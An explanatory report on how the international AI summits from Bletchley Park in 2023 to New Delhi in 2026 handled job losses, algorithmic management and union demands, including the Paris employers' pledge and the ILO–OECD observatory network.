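# Should international AI summits put job losses and worker protection on the agenda?

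## Why did unions object to the first AI summit?

The AI summits, a series of international government meetings on artificial intelligence, began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. They continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is due to host the next on 21 and 22 June 2027. Trade unions have wanted the summits to deal with AI's effects on jobs and working conditions from the start. They first quarrelled openly with a host government two days before the Bletchley summit.

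### How the summits work

The host government largely decides what a summit discusses. In September 2023, the UK government published five objectives to frame the discussion at Bletchley. Most concerned the safety of "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models.

The host also chooses the guests. They include heads of government, ministers, company executives, academics and civil society groups, but they do not all attend the same sessions. On the second day at Bletchley, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a group of allied governments and leaders from ten AI companies, listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ministers from all 28 countries attended a separate set of sessions. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the arrangement to MPs a week later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's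 *Oral evidence* (2023).

Governments usually close a summit with a joint declaration, which is not legally binding. A government that dislikes the wording can decline to sign, as the UK did at Paris in 2025. The minister Twycross (2025) later said that the UK had agreed with much of the Paris text but found too little "practical clarity" in it on global governance.

A declaration can still lead to further action. Clifford told the committee that, besides its declaration, Bletchley had produced a scientific report on AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an agreement that companies would let governments test new models before release, and two further summits to check progress. A summit could similarly commission a study of job losses or get ministers to promise publicly to consult unions. It could not compel employers to act, which takes national law or a collective agreement between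 a union and an employer.

### What unions were asking for

Unions want to take part in the summits, and they want the declarations to include commitments on work. A host could invite a union leader and still publish a declaration that ignores work, or address jobs in the declaration without inviting any workers. Mary Towers, an employment rights officer at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the British union federation, made both kinds of demand when the Royal Academy of Engineering interviewed her before the Bletchley summit. She wanted the summit to commit to including a wider range of people in future discussions. She looked to Parliament for binding rules, and the TUC was drafting its own AI and employment bill, with provisions on consulting workers and explaining automated decisions to them.

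Two kinds of harm are also at issue. One is labor disruption, which covers job losses, reduced hiring and changes in pay or tasks caused by AI. At a conference in the week of the summit, a voice artist described losing most of their work to AI models that developers had trained on recordings from casting sessions, without consent or proper payment. The other is poor conditions for people who still have their jobs. At the same conference, a representative of the Communication Workers Union described postal workers who had to make more deliveries in each shift for no more pay. Both accounts appear in *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023), by the Institute for the Future of Work, the British research body that ran the conference with Warwick Business School. They are individual testimony and do not show how common such cases were.

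The postal workers were complaining about what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Reskilling, meaning training for different tasks or jobs, might help the voice artist but wouldn't help someone whose delivery round has become too fast. "Worker protection" is the wider term for rules and agreements that cover both situations, including consultation, privacy and support for people who lose work.

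### The open letter

On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC coordinated it with Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the American union federation AFL-CIO, the European Trade Union Confederation and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

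The signatories began by quoting the government's statement that AI would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another", but wrote that the organizers had marginalized the workers and communities most affected. They described a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They contrasted these risks with harms already happening, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They also wrote that small businesses and artists were being squeezed out.

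Mass unemployment is missing from that list. The letter's clearest workplace example is dismissal by software, which is a form of algorithmic management. This example suited the argument because the signatories wanted to contrast present harms with speculative ones, and in 2023 large-scale job loss from AI was itself speculative. When the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued against defining AI safety by extreme risks alone, it listed mass unemployment alongside existential risk among the harms that are difficult or impossible to prove. The letter's contrast therefore applies much better to working conditions than to job losses.

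The signatories did not want governments to drop the long-term risks. They wrote that tackling present problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones. Towers said in an interview that the risks of artificial general intelligence were "worthy of consideration and attention", as long as immediate risks were not neglected as a result.

The complaint about the guest list had some basis, because technology employers had a representative body at the summit and employees did not. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and related organizations and seven multilateral bodies as confirmed attendees, but no trade union. It names the United Nations (UN) but not the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. One of the 40 industry bodies was techUK, a trade association. Half of the 40 had their headquarters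 in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

Mozilla and the AI Now Institute both backed the letter, although Mozilla's foundation and the institute had places at the summit. The signatories' description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" is therefore about right. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions, went further and called the exclusion of workers' voices "shameful". Paddy Lillis, who led the British shopworkers' union Usdaw, blamed party politics. In Usdaw's *Global Summit on AI Safety*, he wrote that no one should be surprised to see a Conservative prime minister avoid unions. He recalled that unions, employers and government had devised the furlough scheme together during the pandemic, an example of social dialogue, which means negotiation or consultation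 among those three parties. Labour's shadow science secretary told PoliticsHome that the opposition front bench had not been invited either.

### The case for a small meeting

The UK government had set out its reasons in an introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It defined AI safety broadly enough to include economic harms, but then limited the summit to two dangers. One was misuse, for example in a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of human control over advanced systems. Both are catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm.

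Timing was part of the reasoning. Clifford told MPs that the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. Neither governments nor developers could tell in advance what such systems would be able to do. Sunak's own argument was based more on severity than likelihood. He said in a speech on 26 October that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over for now, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about.

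The officials acknowledged "the potential for mass automation" as a risk, along with misinformation and bias, but held that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could best deal with these risks. They listed the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process among the forums doing such work, but again left out the ILO. They also wanted a focused discussion among about 100 people, and Clifford pointed to the small size of the venue, as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported. The limit was not strict, since about 150 people eventually attended.

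Dividing subjects among forums is reasonable if each forum does its share, but the domestic process looked weak to unions. Officials had pointed to a British white paper on AI regulation, and Sunak promised in his speech of 26 October not to rush into regulating. Two years later, ministers were still being asked in Parliament to hold a meeting on jobs. A written question of December 2025, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for them to bring together technology companies and trade unions to discuss AI's effect on jobs and the economy.

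The narrow agenda did produce results, including a text signed by both the United States and China. Clifford, who had helped run the event and was not a neutral judge, said the testing agreement and the Bengio report were at the upper end of what the organizers had hoped for. He also conceded to MPs that it was "completely legitimate" to say that AI's benefits and harms go far beyond catastrophic risk. Frontier-safety advocates, who want governments to prioritize severe risks from the most capable systems, have since argued that adding labor and other subjects crowds those risks out.

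The government did not answer the open letter directly in its summit papers. On 26 October, Frances O'Grady, a former head of the TUC who now sat in the House of Lords, had asked whether the summit would address risks to workers, including hiring and firing decisions and intrusive surveillance (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The closest the government came to a reply on the guest list was on 28 November, when the junior minister Saqib Bhatti defended it by saying that attendees included civil society "with an important stake in the safe development of frontier AI" and pointing to the government's wider engagement before the event (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). By that test, a union had no obvious claim to an invitation, since its members' stake was in how employers used AI.

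### Employment in the Bletchley documents

Labor issues featured in the preparations for the summit but received less attention as it approached. The UK government's background paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, included a section on labor market disruption. It reported that information technology, finance and law were the sectors most exposed to current AI, and that new roles might roughly offset the jobs lost. According to the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of the consultations before the summit, participants feared that AI, "even safely deployed", could damage employment prospects, especially in the creative industries. As that phrase suggests, job losses fitted badly into a safety summit because a model that passes every safety test can still put voice artists out of work.

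The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* included one session on the risks of integrating AI into society. The session's description covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality, but not jobs.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the word "employment" once, in a list of areas of daily life where AI is already in use. The governments acknowledged that AI also poses risks "in those domains of daily life", which include employment. They affirmed the urgency of addressing fairness, privacy, human oversight and bias, all of which matter to workers whom software monitors or dismisses. But the declaration does not mention job losses, pay, retraining or consultation with workers. It lists companies, civil society and academia among those who must work together on safety, but not unions.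 The governments' agenda for further work covered only frontier risk.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions jobs only as a future opportunity, noting that participants wanted people to have the skills to benefit from "newly created jobs". Some of those present had asked for more, including Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalization. She said AI would change the workplace and that she would applaud "having more people at the table", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

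### Sunak and Musk on jobs

The most public discussion of work came after the formal sessions had ended. On the evening of 2 November, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and founder of the AI company xAI, at Lancaster House in London. When Sunak asked about the labor market, Musk replied, "There will come a point where no job is needed." He said people could keep a job for personal satisfaction, but AI would be able to do everything. He foresaw an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income" instead of a basic one (ITV News, *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time when 'no job is needed'*, 2023). Sunak was uncomfortable with this and answered that he believed work gives people meaning (Henshall, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, 2023). The two men were disagreeing about whether people need jobs at all, whereas the open letter had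 raised the problem of workers being fired by an algorithm.

In a speech closing the summit earlier that evening, Sunak had said people should see AI as a "co-pilot" more than as something that would necessarily replace them. The Institute for the Future of Work responded the next day, noting that work had not been on the formal agenda, though it featured heavily in the executive order on AI that the White House had announced just before the summit. Its main objection was that the co-pilot image fits people who already have well-paid jobs and some control over their day. For many others, employers use the same technology to speed up the work, track it by the minute or pass it to cheaper, less experienced staff. These workers can be worse off even if they keep their jobs, which Sunak's reassurance about replacement did not address.

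The institute wanted firms to assess how a new system would affect workers before introducing it. It cited research showing that the number and quality of jobs rise where firms involve their staff in this way. The institute had developed the assessment method and done the research itself, so some caution is warranted. But its proposal was far more specific than anything about work that the governments had agreed at Bletchley.

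### Seoul, May 2024

Britain co-hosted the second summit with South Korea. In the Commons debate republished as Street Guide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Bhatti presented it as building on the legacy of Bletchley. AI companies made voluntary commitments there to develop frontier models safely, and what happened to those commitments is relevant to anyone who wants a summit pledge on jobs. In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked what the government was doing to make sure the companies kept their word. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the country's AI Security Institute was in discussions with the developers, but she named no penalty. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave work its own program, which also rested on voluntary promises.

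## What did the Paris summit agree on work, and what came of it?

At the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, governments included work in their joint statement and backed a network of bodies that study AI and employment. More than 70 employers also signed a pledge on using AI at work. None of this was binding. A year later, the network was still meeting, but the pledge had few publicly visible results.

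### The French work track

France hosted the summit, with India as co-host, and made the future of work one of its tracks. Sana de Courcelles was the track's envoy. Her team wanted employers and unions to agree on how to use AI responsibly through continuing social dialogue. It also planned to persuade companies to make commitments at the summit, and to connect existing research bodies so that governments would know more about the effects of AI and algorithmic management.

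Workers were much better represented than at Bletchley, whose attendee list included neither a union nor the ILO. On 10 February, de Courcelles moderated a panel on work at the summit itself. According to UNI Europa, the European arm of UNI Global Union, the speakers were UNI's Christy Hoffman, the ILO's director-general Gilbert Houngbo, and the chief executives of Airbus and the staffing company Adecco. A UNI-backed project for African technology workers also had a slot. The project involved Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator who represents people doing moderation and other data work for subcontractors.

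The French Ministry of Labour held a day-long conference alongside the summit. Its program, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), lists sessions on skills, working conditions, and algorithmic management and recruitment. The scheduled speakers included officials from the European and international union confederations, five French union confederations, and several employers' groups. The OECD was also due to present a survey of employers about management by software, a topic related to the 2023 open letter's complaint about workers being fired by an algorithm.

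A British official presented a survey of about 12,500 employees in 13 countries, under the heading that workers were optimistic about AI. In her slides, part of the French Ministry of Labour's *Conférence internationale* (2025), 72 percent of the roughly 8,500 respondents who already used AI for work or thought they would within a year said it was likely to improve their experience at work, and 24 percent said it was not. This result excludes employees who didn't expect to use AI, who may well have been less optimistic.

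The French government wanted companies to adopt AI quickly and to consult their staff. The labor minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, urged companies and employees to approach the technology "with humility and conviction and without panic", according to Brussels Signal's *French labour minister calls for speedy AI integration in business* (2025).

### What the unions wanted

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), whose member unions represent 45 million workers, sent President Emmanuel Macron an open letter as the summit began. Davies reported in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit* that the ETUC wanted governments to regulate AI in the workplace, give unions better representation at future summits and enforce competition law, including by breaking up large technology companies. The ETUC argued that workers would lose any benefit from AI if a handful of companies monopolized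 it. Market power had not been a labor issue in the quarrel over Bletchley.

The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) focused on workplace rights. It wanted a union role in deciding how employers introduce AI, no use of AI to undermine the right to organize, and human oversight of automated decisions on jobs, pay and conditions. According to Scoop's *AI Action Summit*, the ITUC also called for a binding ILO convention on platform work, meaning work people get through apps. An ILO convention is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, so this demand was really for the ILO's own conference that June, and the summit could at most have endorsed it.

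Hoffman spoke more about job losses. She told the summit that "even modest projections" showed AI displacing many millions of people over the next five years, and she wanted employers and unions to negotiate the ground rules. Houngbo expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, according to the ILO. Both could be right, because a country can gain jobs overall while many of the people who lose theirs cannot do the new ones. Those people would still need the support and retraining that Hoffman demanded.

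Other French trade unionists met at a "counter-summit" in a theater less than a kilometer away. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports their complaints about systems already in use. Sandrine Larizza, of the CGT union at the public employment service France Travail, said managers used AI to make staff work faster while cutting their numbers. She said generative AI now answered emails from unemployed people, and that her profession was losing its meaning as the work was broken into small tasks. Marie Vairon, who leads a postal workers' union, described a scheduling tool that La Poste had tested since 2020 and put into general use in 2023, with results she called "not conclusive". The postal bank's chatbot, Lucy, handled about 300,000 calls a month.

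These accounts come from unionists who opposed the systems, and they do not establish how many jobs AI had eliminated. But they were awkward for the host government, which was recommending social dialogue to employers around the world while staff at France Travail, its own public employment service, said AI was making their work worse. The CGT took part in both events, with one official on the ministry's program and Larizza at the theater.

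### The summit statement

The signatories listed six priorities in their statement, one of which was to encourage the use of AI in a way that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They recognized a need for more shared knowledge about AI's effects on the job market and, to act on this priority, backed the creation of a network of observatories to monitor those effects.

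Governments went further on work in Paris than they had at Bletchley, but the Paris statement contains nothing on job losses, consultation or pay. The signatories mentioned protecting consumers but did not use the word "workers". They hoped "to use AI to foster" social dialogue, along with productivity, skills and working conditions, whereas unions wanted dialogue about whether and how employers should use AI.

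The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in *France's AI Action Summit* that the statement's concrete actions were "comparatively few". It counted among them the observatory network, a platform for public-interest AI and some further work on AI's environmental impact. Labor did fairly well by that standard, since it got one of the few new institutions. But governments had promised only to study the problem, without committing to any particular action on what they found.

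### Vance's "pro-worker" AI

At the same summit, the US vice president, JD Vance, promised a "pro-worker growth path for AI", which he explained as making AI "a potent tool for job creation in the United States". He opened his speech by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The promise to workers was the last of his four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The first three were that the administration would keep American AI technology ahead of the rest of the world, oppose excessive regulation and keep AI free of ideological bias.

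Vance argued that AI makes people more productive and "will never replace human beings". He thought too many AI industry leaders missed this when they talked about replacing workers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that weekend that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". Later in the speech, in a passage quoted in Grabien's *J.D. Vance*, Vance connected AI with a "worker-first approach to immigration" and said a well-prepared American workforce would attract businesses that had moved jobs abroad. He said schools would teach students to manage and supervise AI tools. He also mentioned labor organizations, alongside government and business, when he talked about the new jobs and industries AI would create.

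Unions could agree with Vance about training. They differ mainly over who decides how an employer uses AI. Suppose a bank brings in a chatbot to do most of its call-center work. On Vance's account, the policy is pro-worker if the economy grows and staff learn to use AI tools and find better jobs. The ITUC and UNI would want the bank to negotiate with the staff's union before installing the chatbot, and the ITUC would also want regulation to back this up. Vance thought much regulation would prevent that growth. Fortune (2025) quoted his warning that the new industrial revolution would never come "if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks.

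His promise also concerned American workers, so it could conflict with other countries' interests. He would count it as a success if a call center job returned to the United States from abroad, even though a union member in the other country would see it as a loss.

Vance gave little evidence for his forecast that AI will never replace people. Much of what the unions asked for does not depend on whether he is right. For example, the postal workers' complaint about scheduling software would still apply even if La Poste never cut a job.

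### Why the US and UK did not sign

eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reported that the US and the UK declined to sign the statement. Twycross said the British objection concerned global governance, not labor. British officials also kept working on AI and jobs. The slides for the labor ministry conference list the observatory network under the heading "UK", and a British official was scheduled to present observatory findings a year later.

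The American reasons for refusing are less clear. Vance's speech comes closest to explaining them, but he was arguing against regulation in general and did not present his four points as objections to the statement. Labor is an unlikely reason, since the passage on work would have required the US only to support more research, and Vance wanted AI policy to be seen as good for workers. This is an inference from the speech and the statement, as the administration did not address the point.

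### The employers' pledge

The most detailed promises on work came from companies. In the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), they committed themselves to six objectives:

- promoting social dialogue
- investing in skills
- protecting safety, health, autonomy and dignity
- preventing discrimination
- protecting workers' privacy
- spreading the benefits of AI through companies and their supply chains

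Some of the commitments under these headings are fairly specific. Companies promised to promote dialogue with worker representatives about the adoption, deployment and assessment of AI systems, "including through collective bargaining". They promised to protect workers from risks of algorithmic management such as the misuse of digital surveillance. They also promised to require AI suppliers to respect global labor standards, including a living wage, for people who prepare data. This last commitment applies to the workers Kgomo represents, who would gain nothing from a pledge limited to a company's own staff.

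Other commitments are vague or more than an employer can deliver. No company can "ensure AI eliminates biases in recruitment", for example. On job losses, the signatories promised only a "fair transition", by addressing skill mismatches and supporting retraining with unions and employers' organizations. They did not promise to give notice of cuts, move staff to other posts or pay those who had to leave. The pledge would therefore have helped the British postal workers whose delivery rounds had become faster more than the voice artist who had lost most of their work.

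UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) reports that over 70 employers signed the pledge. UNI presented the pledge as part of a push for AI "that supports workers rather than displacing them", which goes further than anything the companies promised. Hoffman was more careful, praising the first signatories but saying that the pledge was "not a replacement for regulation" and that the commitments still had to become concrete actions.

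It is not publicly known whether any frontier AI developer signed the pledge. The ministry's English text has only a bracketed placeholder for company and organization logos where the list of first signatories should be. The French version, the French Ministry of Labour's *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance* (2025), has the same gap. KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* announced that the accounting firm was joining 29 signatories from Impact AI, a business network, but did not name the others. A developer's signature would matter because these companies employ or subcontract much of the data work and choose which tasks to build AI systems for. An employer that only buys a system has less influence over both.

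With the statement and the pledge side by side, it is possible to check what the unions got from Paris.

| Union demand | Result at Paris |
|---|---|
| Better union representation at summits (ETUC) | Partly met. Union leaders spoke at Paris, but governments promised nothing about later summits. |
| Regulation of AI at work (ETUC, ITUC) | Not met. |
| Tougher enforcement of competition law (ETUC) | Not met. Governments listed "avoiding market concentration" as an aim, with no action attached. |
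| A union role in decisions about AI at work (ITUC, UNI) | Met only as a voluntary promise by companies that signed the pledge. |
| Respect for the right to organize (ITUC) | Met only as a voluntary promise in the pledge. |
| Human oversight of automated decisions on jobs and pay (ITUC) | Not met. The pledge covers risks of algorithmic management but does not require human oversight. |
| A binding ILO convention on platform work (ITUC) | Not endorsed in the statement. |
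| Investment in training (UNI) | Met as a voluntary promise in the pledge, without amounts. |

### What happened to the pledge

The signatories agreed on a way to check their progress. An international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025, which companies could use to measure what they had done. Under the pledge, companies' first self-assessments "can be consolidated" and presented at the 2026 G7 summit in France. That wording did not commit any company to publishing its own results.

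There is no public sign that the working group agreed on indicators. CIRANO's *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, a report from a Montreal research center, examined how companies could measure the six commitments. It found that existing standards for corporate sustainability reports already covered working conditions, social dialogue, safety and training, but had critical gaps on the risks and opportunities of AI systems. It proposed a French-Canadian collaboration to develop voluntary indicators for the pledge, which suggests that the indicators did not yet exist.

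The self-assessments are just as hard to find. The G7's labor ministers met in Geneva in June 2026 under the French presidency, and did not mention the pledge, indicators or company reports in their communiqué, G7 (2026). They did announce that the OECD will host an online hub for information on AI training programs. Companies could still have reported to the leaders' summit or in private. But the labor ministers' meeting was an obvious place to mention a French initiative on AI at work, and its absence suggests governments were no longer giving it much attention.

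Some signatories may have kept their promises without announcing it, for example by negotiating an agreement with their unions. But without a list of signatories or a common measure, a union can't show that a company has fallen short, and a company can't easily prove that it has done well.

### The observatory network's first year

The network has lasted better, perhaps because it requires less of its members. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, called it "a voluntary platform for knowledge exchange, capacity-building, and dialogue" when Australia joined. The ILO and the OECD run it. Its members, which include publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit organizations, are meant to monitor the effects of AI and algorithmic management together and align their methods. This could be useful,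 because countries that measure job losses differently cannot learn much from each other's figures.

Most of this research capacity existed before the summit. Germany and the ILO already had observatories, and officials from both were on the ministry's program in February 2025. The network also includes five research labs in France, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Poland that had been working together since February 2024 (Kumar 2026, *AI@Work Labs*). The British member is the Institute for the Future of Work, which had criticized Sunak's "co-pilot" image after Bletchley. The Paris summit added a link between such bodies and the backing of the two international organizations.

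The labs study how particular workplaces use AI, and they want to give more attention to employees who are not managers. Kumar, who leads the project, argued that much existing research looks at individual employees at a single moment, so it reveals little about how their jobs change over time. The labs' first annual report mainly describes the group, reviews other people's research and presents a survey of the five members' priorities. The survey found that they share an interest in job quality, skills and the governance of AI. This groundwork includes no new evidence on whether workers are losing jobs or control over their work.

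On 11 February 2026 the French government held a conference called "1 year on". According to its program, the French Social Ministries' *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), an ILO official was to review the network's first year, and speakers from Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and France were to present their observatories' findings. The OECD and the ILO had separate slots to present their own studies, on AI in small firms and on its use in managing staff. The program lists no joint study by the network's members. So by then the network was giving officials a place to compare national work, but it had not yet produced the shared evidence governments had wanted from it.

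Unions were again on the program, with speakers from the ITUC, UNI, the ETUC and the same five French confederations. Companies including Schneider Electric and the energy group EDF were to describe how they used AI responsibly. In 2025 the pledge had its own half-hour slot, but no session in 2026 mentioned it by name. The opening speakers included India's ambassador to France, whose government was about to host the next summit in New Delhi.

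## What did New Delhi do about jobs, and what have AI companies offered?

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments agreed to encourage training for an economy that uses AI, but their declaration contains nothing on job losses, unions or working conditions. AI companies promised to publish data on how people use their systems, which could help governments study AI's effects on employment. A year earlier, Anthropic wanted economic disruption near the top of the summit agenda.

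### The human capital working group

India prepared the summit through seven working groups, which it called "chakras". One dealt with "human capital", meaning people's skills and knowledge. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), a briefing from the Indian government's press office, gives the group's focus as "equitable skilling and inclusive workforce transitions". At the group's meeting in Guwahati in January 2026, a professor gave a keynote on "Democratizing Competency in the Age of AI" (Press Information Bureau, 2026).

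The work on "workforce transitions" produced two documents, a set of guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on developing an AI workforce. Judging by their titles, they are narrower than the term "workforce transitions", which could also have covered support for people who lose their jobs. Both are meant to help governments prepare for an economy that depends on AI, but neither obliges governments or employers to do anything.

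### The declaration

Governments dealt with human capital in two sentences of the declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of endorsers. In the first, they wrote that realizing AI's promise "requires equipping individuals with relevant skills" and listed ways to do so, including education, AI literacy, vocational courses and training for public officials. In the second, they encouraged international collaboration on reskilling and said they "take note of" the principles and the playbook. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

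The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "jobs", "employment" or "workers", although governments had already named employment as an area where AI poses risks at Bletchley. Suppose an insurer replaces half its claims staff with an AI system. The declaration would encourage the government to retrain the displaced workers, but it does not support a union that wants notice of the cuts or a say in how the system is used, or help the remaining staff if the insurer starts using software to monitor them.

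Governments did not mention the observatory network they had backed in Paris either. They referred only to "existing international and other initiatives", and so gave the network no new task.

Negotiators had settled the passage on human capital before the summit opened on 16 February. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, has the same two sentences word for word, so what speakers said about jobs during the summit week did not change the text.

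The ministry lists 90 countries as endorsers, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes China, as well as the US and the UK, which had both refused to sign in Paris. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, thought that India had made it easier for such different countries to join by avoiding binding rules. The American position supports this explanation. According to TIME, the White House official Michael Kratsios said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but his government still endorsed the non-binding text.

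### Why India emphasized skills

India's government expects AI to create jobs, and it has a young population to employ. More than 65 percent of Indians are under 35, according to the Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026), published four days before the summit. People Matters' *AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, told the summit not to expect "a massive negative impact of AI on jobs". He thought AI would create many more roles.

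The government based its optimism partly on job advertisements. The share of South Asian vacancies related to AI rose from 2.9 to 6.5 percent between January 2023 and March 2025. Officials also cited a World Bank finding that jobs focused on AI pay 28 percent more. These figures show that employers want AI skills, but not that total employment is growing. A software company could advertise more AI posts while hiring fewer junior programmers. Most of the new demand was also for well-paid office work in cities, which does little for the 490 million informal workers the government counts in India.

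Indian officials left another idea out of the declaration. The government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 described a planned AI Economic Council that would "calibrate the pace" of AI adoption in India so that it did not outpace education and training. This is more ambitious than a reskilling program because slower adoption could prevent some job losses, or at least spread them over more years, whereas retraining only helps people adapt.

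### The panels on jobs

The session most directly about labor disruption was "Global Dialogue on AI Usage – Data for Labour Market Resilience", held on 17 February. Panelists discussed early evidence that AI was putting pressure on the employment of younger workers in exposed occupations. *Labour Market Resilience in Focus as India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from India's e-governance agency NeGD, repeated this point. The finding is awkward for the Indian government, which regards its young workforce as its main advantage.

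Several speakers wanted more than training. *AI Era Demands Skills & Social Protection for Job Market Resilience* (2026), from the news agency IANS, quotes Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, as saying that preparing for AI "also demands strong social protection systems". Hector de Revoire of Microsoft pointed out that most evidence on AI and employment comes from a few countries, particularly the United States, and that many emerging economies have no data. The panelists still wanted governments to act before they had perfect information. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report that began at Bletchley, called for international coordination because countries without access to AI would be at a disadvantage.

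Speakers at a panel on the summit's first day were more optimistic. They argued that AI could match people to jobs and help them retrain, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Kicks Off* (2026). They also supported mandatory impact assessments, which would go further than anything in the declaration. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening ceremony on 19 February that "we must invest in workers", according to New India Abroad's *AI must not replace human potential, but augment it* (2026).

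### Were unions involved?

Unions had a much less prominent place on the program in New Delhi than in Paris. The speakers named in IANS's report on the 17 February panel were government officials, a Microsoft executive and an academic. The summit had more than 500 sessions, so a trade unionist may have spoken at another one.

Around the time of the summit, on 12 February, Indian unions held a national strike against new labor codes rather than the summit itself. They said the codes undermined collective bargaining and the right to form unions. Nandita Haksar, who has written a book on automation and Indian car workers, described the strike in an opinion article for Scroll.in (2026). She complained that the summit had just one session on employability, where almost all the speakers told workers to improve their skills. There was more than one such session, but much of what officials and executives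 said the week of the summit fits her description.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organization, made a similar criticism in *India AI Summit* (2026), judging that job displacement and poor conditions for data workers were "either marginal or absent" from the sessions. "Absent" is too strong for job displacement, given the panel on 17 February. The institute was more persuasive on who benefits from reskilling, arguing that the debate had concentrated on white-collar professions, while informal workers have very little access to formal retraining.

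In March, Indian affiliates of IndustriALL, a global federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, met in New Delhi. According to IndustriALL's *Indian unions unite around organizing and Just Transition* (2026), they complained that employers and the government were consulting them less, and they accepted that they could not stop technological change but wanted to influence who gained from it. Earlier that month, the ILO had listed a webinar on developments since the Paris summit, where governments, employers' groups and workers' organizations were invited to exchange ideas. Unions therefore had a clearer place in that follow-up than at the summit.

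### Amodei's statement after Paris

Some AI executives had wanted the summits to pay more attention to labor. After the Paris summit, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase unions and campaigners had used about Bletchley. He wanted three subjects at the top of the next agenda: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced systems, and the economic transition. He thought AI could bring "the largest change to the global labor market in human history", possibly by 2026 or 2027.

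This makes it hard to argue that the whole industry treated labor as a side issue. Amodei also worries about catastrophic risk and wanted governments to discuss both, but he asked them to do less about labor. On security, he wanted them to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, while on work he wanted them to start by measuring AI's economic effects and "eventually" make policies that share the benefits. He was concerned with how people would share in the new wealth, and did not mention unions or employees' influence over how employers use AI.

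Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its technology as powerful, but that does not fully explain its predictions of mass disruption, which also invite regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's impact on jobs and the economy, and that Amodei argued in an essay that government should promise support to people who lose out financially. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced the company's proposals for such support, which were for the US government and not for a summit.

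### Training offers from other companies

On the weekend of the Paris summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI had also brought up the balance of power between capital and labor. His company made a more modest offer in New Delhi, where The Asia Group reported that it would work with Indian institutes to train 100,000 developers and students. Microsoft promised AI training for 20 million Indian workers by 2028. Google announced a $30 million fund for AI in government, another for science, and a climate technology center. These might create some jobs but were not labor programs.

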